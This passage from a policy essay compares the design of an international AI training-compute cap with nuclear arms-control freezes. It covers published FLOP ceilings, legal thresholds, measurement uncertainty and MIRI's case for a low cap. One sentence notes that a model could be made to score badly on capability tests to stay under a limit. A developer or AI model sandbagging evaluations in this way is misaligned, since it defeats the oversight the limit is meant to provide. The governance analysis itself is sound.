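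His argument would apply equally to a common cap. A government that thinks today's training runs are already too large might refuse a cap at their size, for fear that the other side would then lose interest in a lower one. It could have this reason to refuse even if it weren't behind, because the cap would let everyone train up to the same level.

### A ban on making more fissile material

Nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. For 70 years governments have discussed a ban on producing more of either for weapons, which would freeze stocks at roughly their present size. In 1955 the United States concluded that nobody could verify the elimination of existing stocks any longer, so President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1956 to halt production instead and at least roughly cap the stocks.

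Johnson offered this halt together with his missile freeze in 1964, and the Soviet Union refused it too, saying that inspections might reveal the size of its stockpile and endanger its security. According to the history by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Soviet stocks were still much lower than American ones, but the US Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the gap would narrow after 1965 and that a halt might eventually stop benefiting the United States. The leading country's interest in a freeze apparently also depended on the size of its lead.

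The two countries did reach a less formal understanding. In April 1964 Johnson announced that the United States would cut plutonium production by 20 per cent and enriched uranium production by 40 per cent over four years. By prior arrangement, the Soviet and British leaders announced their own cuts. There were no inspections, and the agency doubted that the Soviet Union fully kept its promise.

Decades later, the countries with the largest stocks of fissile material had more than they needed. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have declared that they no longer produce it for weapons. Most outside experts thought China had stopped as well, although it never formally said so. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban such production everywhere. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, agreed on terms for the talks. The terms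 left open whether the treaty would deal with existing stocks.

Pakistan has blocked the talks for most of the time since 2009, which it can do because the conference works by consensus. It argues that a ban on future production alone would make its disadvantage against India permanent. India has a large stock of power-reactor plutonium that could be used for weapons, and a 2008 exemption from international export rules lets it import uranium for civilian reactors and save its own for bombs. Pakistan wants a treaty that also reduces the differences between existing stocks. Some diplomats suspect that other governments also want the delay and are content to let Pakistan take the blame. Negotiations had not begun by 2025.

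Pakistan's objection to the proposed ban on producing fissile material for weapons is especially relevant to compute because the ban would stop every country from producing more, regardless of how much it already had. Pakistan refuses because this would preserve the existing inequality in stockpiles.

### Warheads in 2020, and the end of New START

The most recent proposals came when the United States and Russia had nearly equal arsenals. New START, which they signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It was due to expire in February 2021, and the Trump administration wanted any extension to come with a limit on all nuclear warheads, including short-range and stored ones. Outside experts estimated that the United States had about 3,800 warheads in its stockpile and Russia about 4,300.

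On 20 October 2020 the Russian foreign ministry agreed to freeze the total number of warheads for a year if the United States extended New START for the same period and made no further demands. The US State Department welcomed the offer and said it was ready to meet at once to complete a verifiable agreement. For the Americans, that meant defining a warhead, declaring how many each side had and checking the declarations. Russia considered these further demands. The two governments had agreed to a freeze in principle but not on how to establish the level, and they never completed a deal. In February 2021 the new president, Joe Biden, extended New START for five years without the warhead freeze.

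The United States had also wanted China to take part. China had about 320 warheads, less than a tenth of the American stockpile. In July 2020, a senior Chinese diplomat said that his country would be happy to join if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. This was a polite refusal, and it shows how a country that is far behind can use the principle of equality against the leader.

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026 and could not be extended again. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe its numerical limits for one more year if the United States did too. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally accepted. The treaty expired on schedule, and Trump said he wanted experts to work on a new and better one. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United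 States did.

Few limits could have been easier to agree on, since both governments already knew the numbers, had lived with them for years and had to do nothing new to comply. Verification was weak because Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 and inspections had stopped before then. China's arsenal had also grown to about 600 warheads by 2025, and American opponents of the limits thought the United States might soon need more weapons to deter two large rivals. An existing level can lose its appeal because of a country that isn't in the negotiations. If the United States and China alone capped training compute, they would likewise have to consider what companies elsewhere might do.

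### How far a common ceiling would help

| Proposal | Who offered it | Offerer's position in what it would freeze | Who held out | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and bombers, 1964 | United States | Well ahead | Soviet Union | SALT I, after a Soviet build-up |
| Medium-range missiles in Europe, 1982 | Soviet Union | Well ahead in missiles | United States | Both sides at zero in 1987 |
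| Fissile material, since 1993 | Most governments | Many had larger stocks; most had no weapons | Pakistan | No treaty |
| All warheads, 2020 | Russia, after American pressure | Slightly ahead | Neither; they disagreed over verification | New START extended without it |
| New START limits, 2025 | Russia | About equal | United States | Treaty expired |

In the cases with a clear gap, the side that refused was behind and either planned to catch up or wanted to keep the option of doing so. The Soviet Union in 1964 and NATO in 1982 then built the weapons that a freeze would have ruled out, and later got agreements they preferred. Governments that know this history have a reason to refuse a freeze and wait for better terms.

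A party that is behind doesn't always refuse a freeze, though. In late 1963 Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, proposed freezing nuclear weapons in Poland, Czechoslovakia and the two German states, where NATO had more of them than the Soviet side did. Poland had little prospect of getting its own and feared that West Germany would, so, like Japan in 1922, it preferred a freeze that kept it behind to what it expected without one. The Western governments refused because they relied on nuclear weapons to make up for their smaller conventional forces.

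A common ceiling removes the main reason for refusing a freeze. In 1964, a ceiling at the American level would have let the Soviet Union build about 630 more land-based missiles. New START shows that a party below a common ceiling can still accept it. Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) says that in 2009 the two presidents were considering limits between 500 and 1,100 delivery vehicles. They settled on 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. When the treaty took effect in early 2011, Russia had 521 and the United States 882, so Russia had room to add and the United States had to cut.

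However, such a ceiling is harder for the leader to accept. The United States could accept New START because it was already reducing its forces and didn't want more missiles. In 1964 it proposed a freeze that would have preserved its lead, and it never offered to wait for the Soviet Union to catch up. The leading AI developers in 2026 wanted to keep growing, so their government would be giving up much more than the United States did in 2010. The leader, rather than the country behind it, may therefore be the one to refuse a common ceiling at the frontier.

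Other objections would remain whichever kind of limit the parties chose. A trailing country might still fear that inspectors would learn too much about its data centres, as the Soviet Union feared they would about its missiles. It could also complain, as Tsarapkin did, that the leader wanted to limit only what it no longer needed to expand, since a cap on training runs would not restrict the use of finished models.

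Pakistan's complaint about stocks would be harder to answer. Suppose the ceiling is 5×10^26 FLOP, and a run of that size takes about 145,000 chips 100 days. If the leader has 5 million such chips and its rival has 1 million, the leader can do 34 of these runs at once and the rival 6. The ceiling limits the size of each run equally for both countries, but the leader can test many more ideas and use far more chips to run the resulting models. A rival that cared about this difference would see the ceiling much as Pakistan sees the proposed ban on producing fissile material.

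## Where published AI proposals and laws have put the number

Researchers and campaigners have been drafting compute caps since 2023, and legislators have written amounts of training compute into several laws. These texts are some evidence of which levels come to mind first, because each drafter had to choose a number or find a way to avoid one. Most chose a power of ten. Those who wanted to stop at the current level usually described it in words instead of giving a figure.

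### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The best-known proposal to stop at the frontier is "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. Its signatories called on AI laboratories to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable model available to the public, eight days earlier.

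A named model has many of the features Schelling looked for in a focal point. Everyone who followed AI had heard of GPT-4, it was unique, and people could understand the proposal without calculating anything. The limit was also the same for every company, so those behind OpenAI could keep training until they matched GPT-4. One signatory, Elon Musk, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

But "powerful" could mean capability or training compute, and a company with better algorithms might have surpassed GPT-4 using fewer FLOP. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's training compute, which the research group Epoch AI later estimated at about 2×10^25 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI that uses both measures. It covers models above 10^25 FLOP and also refers to capabilities expected to exceed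 GPT-4's, though PauseAI admits that the second test may be hard to enforce.

A named model also goes out of date. EconoTimes put the leading models of late 2026 at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about fifty times GPT-4's estimated compute.

### Ceilings from 10^24 to 10^27

Later in 2023, the campaigner Andrea Miotti drafted a treaty under which states would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21 (*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti, 2023). The ban would have started at about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute. In a companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), he described 10^24 as "around the size of ChatGPT", which OpenAI had launched the year before. Like the signatories of the pause letter, he pointed to a familiar product, but he chose an earlier one and used a round number. He also argued that most AI development needed far less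 compute and that human-level AI might be close. These are reasons for a low ceiling, but they don't favour 10^24 over, say, 3×10^24.

Tolga Bilge drafted another treaty in the same year. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could train any above 2.5×10^25. The second figure is unusual in not being a power of ten. It is slightly above Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so Bilge may have meant it as the frontier of the time plus a small margin.

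Both men then helped write *A Narrow Path* (2024). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists its limits as a ban above 10^27 FLOP and licences above 10^25. Within about a year, the ceiling in Miotti's proposals had risen a thousandfold and the one in Bilge's fortyfold. The largest known training run had grown only two- or threefold, so they weren't raising their ceilings to follow the frontier.

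*A Narrow Path* is stricter than that figure suggests, because it also limits processing speed to 10^19 FLOP per second. A system running at that speed for a year would perform about 3×10^26 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed the same ceiling and licensing level in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023), which he revised in 2025. His speed limit is ten times higher, so a developer could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days.

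It is less clear whether another proposed ceiling, 10^25 FLOP, would trigger scrutiny or a ban. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) set out how governments could build a "pause button" for large training runs. They give 10^25 FLOP as an example of the "initial ceiling" that regulatory proposals often cite, and say that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten list the same figure as a limit above which training is prohibited. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the difference is probably more than a misreading. It shows how easily people can reuse a threshold for scrutiny as a threshold for a ban.

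The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025 returns to 10^24 for the ban and requires monitoring and approval above 10^22. They describe the ceiling as slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10^24. But DeepSeek-V3 took relatively little compute to train for its quality. The ceiling is about 1/500 of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025, which Epoch AI estimated at up to about 5×10^26. MIRI chose such a low number mainly as a precaution.

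The draft would still let people use existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, including those at the frontier, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025. The Washington Naval Treaty made a similar exception when it let Britain keep the oversized *Hood*.

The table compares these ceilings with the largest known run when each text appeared. The comparisons are approximate because they rely on Epoch AI's estimates of about 2×10^25 FLOP for 2023, 5×10^25 for most of 2024 and up to 5×10^26 for 2025.

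| Date | Text | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Ceiling compared with the largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | "Pause Giant AI Experiments" | No figure; GPT-4's power | None | The same |
| 2023 | Bilge's treaty | 2.5×10^25 | 10^23, joint laboratory only | Slightly higher |
| Late 2023 | Miotti's treaty | 10^24 | 10^21 | A twentieth |
| 2024 | *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 20 times higher |
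| 2025 revision | *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | At least twice as high |
| 2025 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, or closer scrutiny only | None separately | A fiftieth |
| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | A five-hundredth |
| August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, first option | No figure; any improvement | None | Each company's own level |

Five of the six numerical ceilings are powers of ten, and so are all the levels for licensing or monitoring. Only Bilge's ceiling was close to the frontier when he wrote it. The others range from 1/500 to 20 times the size of the largest known run.

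### A pause without a number

The proposal in the last row comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested several ways for the US government to slow its own AI companies, and thought similar measures might work internationally. The simplest was a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally.

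The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. That would leave none for training, so inspectors wouldn't need to know the size of any previous run. Companies could still make their existing models cheaper to run, and might stockpile training data for when the pause ended. Lifland and colleagues regard it as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under other controls.

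This preserves the status quo more literally than any ceiling in FLOP, and it avoids arguments over the number. But it is an own-level freeze, because it would stop each company at its current level. The US government could impose that on American companies. If it asked China to accept the same rule, China would have Pakistan's reason to refuse.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set no compute threshold because they deal mainly with verification. A framework convention proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024), which Scholefield and colleagues review, would stop development at an "unacceptable" level of risk instead of at a fixed amount of compute.

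### The numbers already in law

Legislators use compute thresholds to decide which developers have to follow a rule. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) explains that laws have to identify which models pose the greatest dangers. Training compute serves as a first filter.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers of models above that threshold must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents, and the largest companies must also publish a safety framework.

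Neither law forbids training a larger model. A developer could carry out a 10^28 FLOP training run under either law if it met these duties. Aguirre criticizes the AI Act on similar grounds, saying it would not directly prevent anyone from developing a dangerous system.

The Californian figure dates from October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. That was about five times GPT-4's estimated compute, and no known model had reached it. California's legislature used the same number in SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order. The frontier had also passed the threshold, and the largest runs used about five times that much compute.

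This is the best evidence in these texts that publishing a number can lead later drafters to adopt it. The legislators had a practical reason to reuse it, since companies and officials already knew what it meant. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly list building on existing policy, such as the AI Act and Biden's order, as an advantage of compute thresholds. The campaign group ControlAI also asks governments to require a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP, the figure used in the AI Act.

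### Legal thresholds as rivals to the frontier

A negotiator who proposed a ceiling well away from these figures would have to explain why. When MIRI explained its thresholds on the forum LessWrong, for example, a reader pointed out that 10^24 FLOP was far below what current law calls "frontier" or "systemic risk", and warned that people might dismiss it as outside the range of acceptable policy. A model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP would be illegal under MIRI's agreement but would not trigger the duties that apply above 10^25 in Europe or 10^26 in California.

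The reader supported MIRI's proposal and thought the comparison might help it. The EU and the US government were already retreating from some of their AI rules, which could persuade people that regulators didn't know where the danger lay and that a stricter halt was safer. The reader thought legislators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility, not from an analysis of safety. MIRI agreed and hoped its own analysis would be useful to regulators.

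The objection is weaker than it looks, because thresholds for paperwork and for bans serve different purposes. A government could reasonably require safety reports above 10^25 FLOP and prohibit training only above 10^27, as *A Narrow Path* would. Scholefield and colleagues find that international proposals generally use lower thresholds than laws do, but some of the figures they compare are for licences and others are for restricting training to an international laboratory. For Miotti's treaty, they cite the 10^21 level at which regulation begins, not the 10^24 ceiling. When only bans are compared, the proposals fall both above and below the thresholds in laws.

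Negotiators would be somewhat drawn to 10^25 and 10^26 in talks about a ceiling. Officials and companies already measure compute against these thresholds, which gives the thresholds an advantage over a newly invented figure. But having two makes it harder to settle on one, as in Schelling's example of a department store with several lost-and-found desks. The first is European and the second began with an American president, so a Chinese negotiator would have little reason to treat either as the obvious choice. Companies would also resist a ban on exceeding a level they had accepted for reporting. David Sacks objected to a threshold of 10^25 even for safety rules.

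A ceiling of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would now require a large reduction in training compute. If the leading models of late 2026 did use about 10^27 FLOP, those ceilings would be a hundredth and a tenth of the frontier. The frontier would also be close to the 10^27 ceiling in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, so negotiators could agree on that number whether they wanted a memorable figure or a halt at the current level. But if the largest training run kept growing fourfold a year, it would be more than twice that ceiling within seven months.

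### Drafts that nobody had to negotiate

People drafting compute thresholds clearly choose round numbers. That isn't good evidence that governments would agree on one, because these drafters didn't have to match anyone else's choice or win a rival's consent. Nearly all the proposed ceilings come from people campaigning for tighter control of AI, and a government that wanted large models would probably have started from different figures.

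The texts aren't independent of each other. Miotti and Bilge each worked on two of the six numerical ceilings, and Miotti drew on Bilge's treaty when he wrote his own. With so few authors, the preference for powers of ten could partly be a habit they picked up from one another.

A round number can also be a placeholder. Someone who doesn't know whether danger begins at 10^24 or 10^26 has no reason to write 3.7×10^24, which would imply knowledge nobody has. Scher and colleagues say governments should revisit the paper's figures, and Miotti wanted states to review his at least once a year. Two drafters who choose the same number may also count operations differently. Miotti's treaty counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit operations or count the total, whichever is higher.

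Negotiators have moved away from round numbers when they had something to gain. In 1922, the naval powers raised Hughes's round tonnage limits by 5 per cent so that Japan could keep the battleship *Mutsu*. A government that wanted to protect a half-finished training run might similarly push to raise a draft ceiling of 10^27.

The first number could matter more than intended because it might be hard to change. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto new thresholds. The agreement's director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless both countries approved. Either government could therefore block any lasting change, and a convenient round figure that negotiators accepted as a temporary measure might remain for years.

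## Whether negotiators could identify the current frontier

A cap at the current frontier can work as a focal point only if both governments have the same training run in mind and roughly agree on how much compute it used. Developers rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, so most figures in public debate are outside estimates, many of them from Epoch AI.

### The published figure and its error

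Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. It estimated that the run took 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost about $490 million, based on details of how xAI had trained the previous model, Grok 3, and assumptions about how much the company had scaled up. Epoch AI warned that xAI's public statements are often vague, so the true figure could be quite different.

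Converting chip-hours to FLOP adds uncertainty. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. They typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of the maximum, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. At those rates, 246 million chip-hours comes to between 2.7×10^26 and 4.4×10^26 FLOP, somewhat less than the published figure.

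Epoch AI prefers to count the operations used in training, which for most language models means multiplying the number of weights by the amount of training text and then by six. Training a model with 400 billion weights on a single pass through 15 trillion words and word fragments takes about 3.6×10^25 operations (FLOP). But the developers of the largest models seldom disclose the number of weights or the amount of text.

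When Epoch AI has little other evidence, it estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use the method for models that reason at length before answering, because their scores also depend on how long they run. It therefore gave no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and said only that both had probably passed 10^25 FLOP.

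Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades and is 90 per cent confident that the true value lies within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, depending on the grade. Even in the best grade, an estimate of 5×10^26 has a range of 1.7×10^26 to 1.5×10^27. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, 4.6×10^26, falls within that range, so nobody outside xAI can be sure which of its two models took more compute.

A company can correct an outsider's guess about a model's training compute without disclosing the exact figure. Willison (2025) reproduces a note from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. From similar comments, Epoch AI could only narrow the model's compute to between 1.1×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

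Even less is known about how much compute the closed models of 2026 used. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. It quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of about 10^27 for Mythos, which he based on Anthropic's overall chip supply and later halved.

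A company's chip supply is a poor guide to the size of its largest run. Final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on computing for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Chip supply can still help rule out very large runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI researcher Josh You says that a 10^27 FLOP run would take at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all purposes.

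Governments could identify the frontier more accurately than this. The United States could require its own companies to disclose their compute figures, but China would have to rely on intelligence or trust the American account.

The two sides might still converge on a published estimate that was wrong. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, it used Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 as a reference. Negotiators could do the same. But if the run had actually used 8×10^26 FLOP, a cap at 5×10^26 would require a cut, and the leading side would know this before its rival.

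### The largest run and the best model

The largest run doesn't always produce the most capable model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how this happened.

Developers first pre-train a model on a huge amount of text and then post-train it for particular uses. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the model's weights to make successful answers more likely. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on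 pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new methods gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million with the old ones. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and probably lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

Two negotiators who both proposed to stop at the frontier might mean different models, since the most capable model may not be the one trained with the most compute. The choice affects how strict the cap would be. If the most capable model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the largest run took 5×10^26, a cap at the largest run would let the most capable model's developer apply the same methods with five times as much compute.

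The parties would also have to agree on which compute to count. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning, a form of post-training, separately from the main total. That hardly mattered when post-training was 1 per cent of the compute. But by one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to 100 per cent in eight months, and including it would double the total. Epoch AI didn't expect such growth to last much more than a year.

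Synthetic data raises the harder question of whether a model's training compute includes the compute used to train another model that wrote its training text. If a large model took 5×10^26 FLOP to train and wrote training text for a small one that took 5×10^25, the small model's total is either 5×10^25 or more than ten times that, depending on whether the large model's training counts.

A run's measured compute also depends on how the parties count operations in different number formats. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. The leader would have reason to favor a high count for its past run, which would raise the cap, and a low count when the parties checked its next run against that cap, so an agreement would need the same counting rules for both.

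### What delay does to the number

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90 per cent range of four- to sixfold. If the largest run used 5×10^26 FLOP and this growth continued, the largest would use 2.5×10^27 FLOP one year later and 1.25×10^28 after two years. The range for the growth rate alone would put the two-year figure anywhere from 8×10^27 to 1.8×10^28 FLOP.

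Suppose negotiators draft a ceiling of 10^27 when the largest run is 5×10^26, to leave developers room to double. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it passes the ceiling in about five months. If the agreement takes effect after a year, the ceiling is only 40 per cent of the largest run, and developers have to scale back. A delay of this length is realistic. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* assumes that the institute's own draft would take effect one to two years later.

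At this rate, a threefold error in measuring the frontier equals about eight months of growth. If negotiators argued for a year over the exact size of the largest run, the delay could introduce a larger error than the one they corrected.

However, growth may have slowed. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, released in February 2025, is 4.6×10^26 FLOP, and the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is about 10^27. The largest reported run only slightly more than doubled in 19 months, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have made it nearly 13 times as large. Both figures are uncertain, and someone may have completed a larger run that outsiders haven't estimated.

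In September 2025 Epoch AI expected growth in training compute to return to its earlier trend because companies were adding chips quickly. But Epoch AI also finds that longer training runs account for about a third of the increase since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. If training compute only doubled each year, the frontier would reach the draft ceiling of 10^27 after one year.

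### Better methods under a fixed cap

Under a cap, developers could still improve their models through algorithmic progress. MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and says that newer data suggest a much faster rate. Barnett's range is threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table applies Ho and colleagues' threefold rate, and illustrative sixfold and sixteenfold rates from within Barnett's range, to a ceiling of 5×10^26 FLOP.

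| Yearly algorithmic progress | Gain after two years | Compute that a run at the ceiling would then be worth with today's methods (FLOP) | Compute that would then match today's 5×10^26 run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 9 times | 4.5×10^27 | 5.6×10^25 |
| Sixfold | 36 times | 1.8×10^28 | 1.4×10^25 |
| Sixteenfold | 256 times | 1.3×10^29 | 2×10^24 |

Developers would need about 16, 27 and 41 months to get the same gains from larger runs alone, if runs grew fivefold a year. Even the lowest rate would therefore give them more than half the progress that two years of unrestricted scaling would have added.

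These figures may be too high for a world with a cap. Researchers achieved the past rates while they could test ideas in ever larger runs, and some improvements may only be noticeable at a larger scale. MIRI's draft would also restrict the research itself. But a cap at the current frontier would hold capabilities at their current level only if algorithmic progress slowed very sharply.

### Rushing to finish before the date

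If the ceiling will be the largest training run completed by some future date, the leader has a reason to complete a larger one before then. Doing so would raise the limit, and it may also leave the leader with a model that nobody else has, because an agreement could allow continued use of existing models, as MIRI's draft does. Having that model might matter more to the leader than the higher limit, since under a common ceiling the rival could train up to that limit too.

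A rushed run would be affordable. At Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1 billion. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026).

A very large training run could also be quick. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts that Memphis data centre's computing power at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in August 2026. If each did 4×10^14 operations a second on the same run, they would reach 5×10^26 FLOP in 13 days and 10^27 in 26. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027. Together these would take nearly 5×10^27 FLOP.

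Producing a good model would take longer, because developers have to test their methods and prepare data first. But a developer that only wanted to raise the ceiling could train an ordinary model for far longer than is useful. No developer has faced a deadline of this kind, so any estimate of how many would do this is a guess.

Some runs would probably be unfinished on whatever date the parties chose. In the filing that Willison quotes, from May 2026, SpaceX said that Grok 5 was "currently being trained". Suppose that on the reference date the largest completed run is 5×10^26 FLOP, and another has used 8×10^26 of a planned 2×10^27. The ceiling could be any of these:

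- 5×10^26, if only completed runs count. The unfinished model is then already over the limit, and the parties have to decide whether its developer may keep it.
- 8×10^26, if they count the work done by that date.
- 2×10^27, if they count what the developer had planned.

Negotiators disagreed about unfinished battleships in 1922 and unfinished submarines in 1972, and chose a different rule each time. For training runs, counting the work done by the reference date seems the easiest rule to defend. Chip logs can show that work, and a developer can't increase it by announcing a bigger plan. Counting only completed runs would invite disputes over when a run is complete, because a developer can release a model and later resume training it.

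### Other ways to fix the status quo

The parties could define the cap by naming a model, as the 2023 pause letter did with GPT-4. "No larger than Grok 4" is easy to understand, and the limit would stay the same during the talks. The parties could also agree on it before anyone had established how much compute the model took to train. But inspectors would need that number in FLOP to check a new training run against the limit, and the company that knows it might prefer to report a high one. Writing Epoch AI's estimate into the agreement would avoid relying on the company, but the estimate could be well above or below the compute actually used.

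A past cutoff date would remove developers' reason to rush, as it did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But inspectors would have to reconstruct old training runs from the records of companies with an interest in the result. The agreement would also need a cutoff date for which existing models people could keep using. If that date were in the future, developers would still have a reason to rush.

With a declared and audited maximum, developers would report their largest runs and inspectors would check them. Under a common ceiling, inspectors could start with the largest claim and work down until they confirmed one. There should be few to check, since Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 notable models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Exaggeration would be risky because a large run leaves evidence outside the company's own records. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took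 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, so a company that claimed a run twice as large on similar chips would have to account for roughly twice as much electricity.

An audited maximum would be the easiest of these limits to enforce, since inspectors could measure new runs by the same rules as the run that set the limit. But companies would have to reveal much about how they train models, and a government with a secret military run would have to disclose it or leave it out of the count. Nobody would know the figure until the audit was over, so it couldn't help the parties converge on a cap before then.

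A capability index would avoid the dispute over FLOP. Epoch AI publishes one that combines many tests into a single score. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anyone can see which released model is ahead, and a limit on the score would account for algorithmic progress.

However, the leading score can change quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by 11 November. A single score also hides differences between fields. In September, Astra was ahead in mathematics but behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Enforcement would be the hardest part, as with any limit on capabilities, and a developer could stay under the limit by making its model do badly on the tests.

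The parties could combine two of these methods by agreeing early on a past date and leaving the figure to an audit. The date would give them something simple to converge on, and the audit would produce a number that inspectors could enforce. But both governments would be accepting a ceiling before confirming its size. If the largest run was American, the Chinese government would have more to learn from the audit and might refuse to sign until it had seen the result.

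## What pushes the number below the current frontier

Even if both governments knew exactly how much compute the largest run had used, one of them might want a much lower ceiling. It might think runs of that size are already too close to danger. It might also be responding to worried voters, or proposing a lower ceiling than it expects to get.

### The case for a safety margin

MIRI has made the fullest argument for a low ceiling, in a post explaining why its draft agreement prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI wanted the ceiling to allow the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising the risk of a catastrophe. Too low a ceiling would give up some of AI's benefits, but nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence, so a ceiling set too high could let someone build one.

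Researchers can't calculate how much training compute would make a model dangerous. Scaling laws describe how a model's ability to predict text improves with the compute used to pre-train it, and companies use them with a few small training runs to forecast how a large model will perform. But these forecasts don't show whether the model could help build a weapon or carry out AI research. Scaling laws also assume that methods and data stay the same, and both have been improving quickly.

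MIRI thinks current models may be close to some dangerous capabilities. When it wrote the post, AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. There was also anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. If many people had a system that could do such research by itself, any limits on research would be much harder to verify.

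A low ceiling also leaves a margin for algorithmic progress before an agreement takes effect. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training run 1/500 the size of today's largest would match it after about five and a half years. If efficiency grows sixtyfold each year, the smaller run would match it after about 18 months.

MIRI compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. A government that doubted the danger, or feared that its rival would continue development, might not agree. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and they are willing to halt development for decades if necessary.

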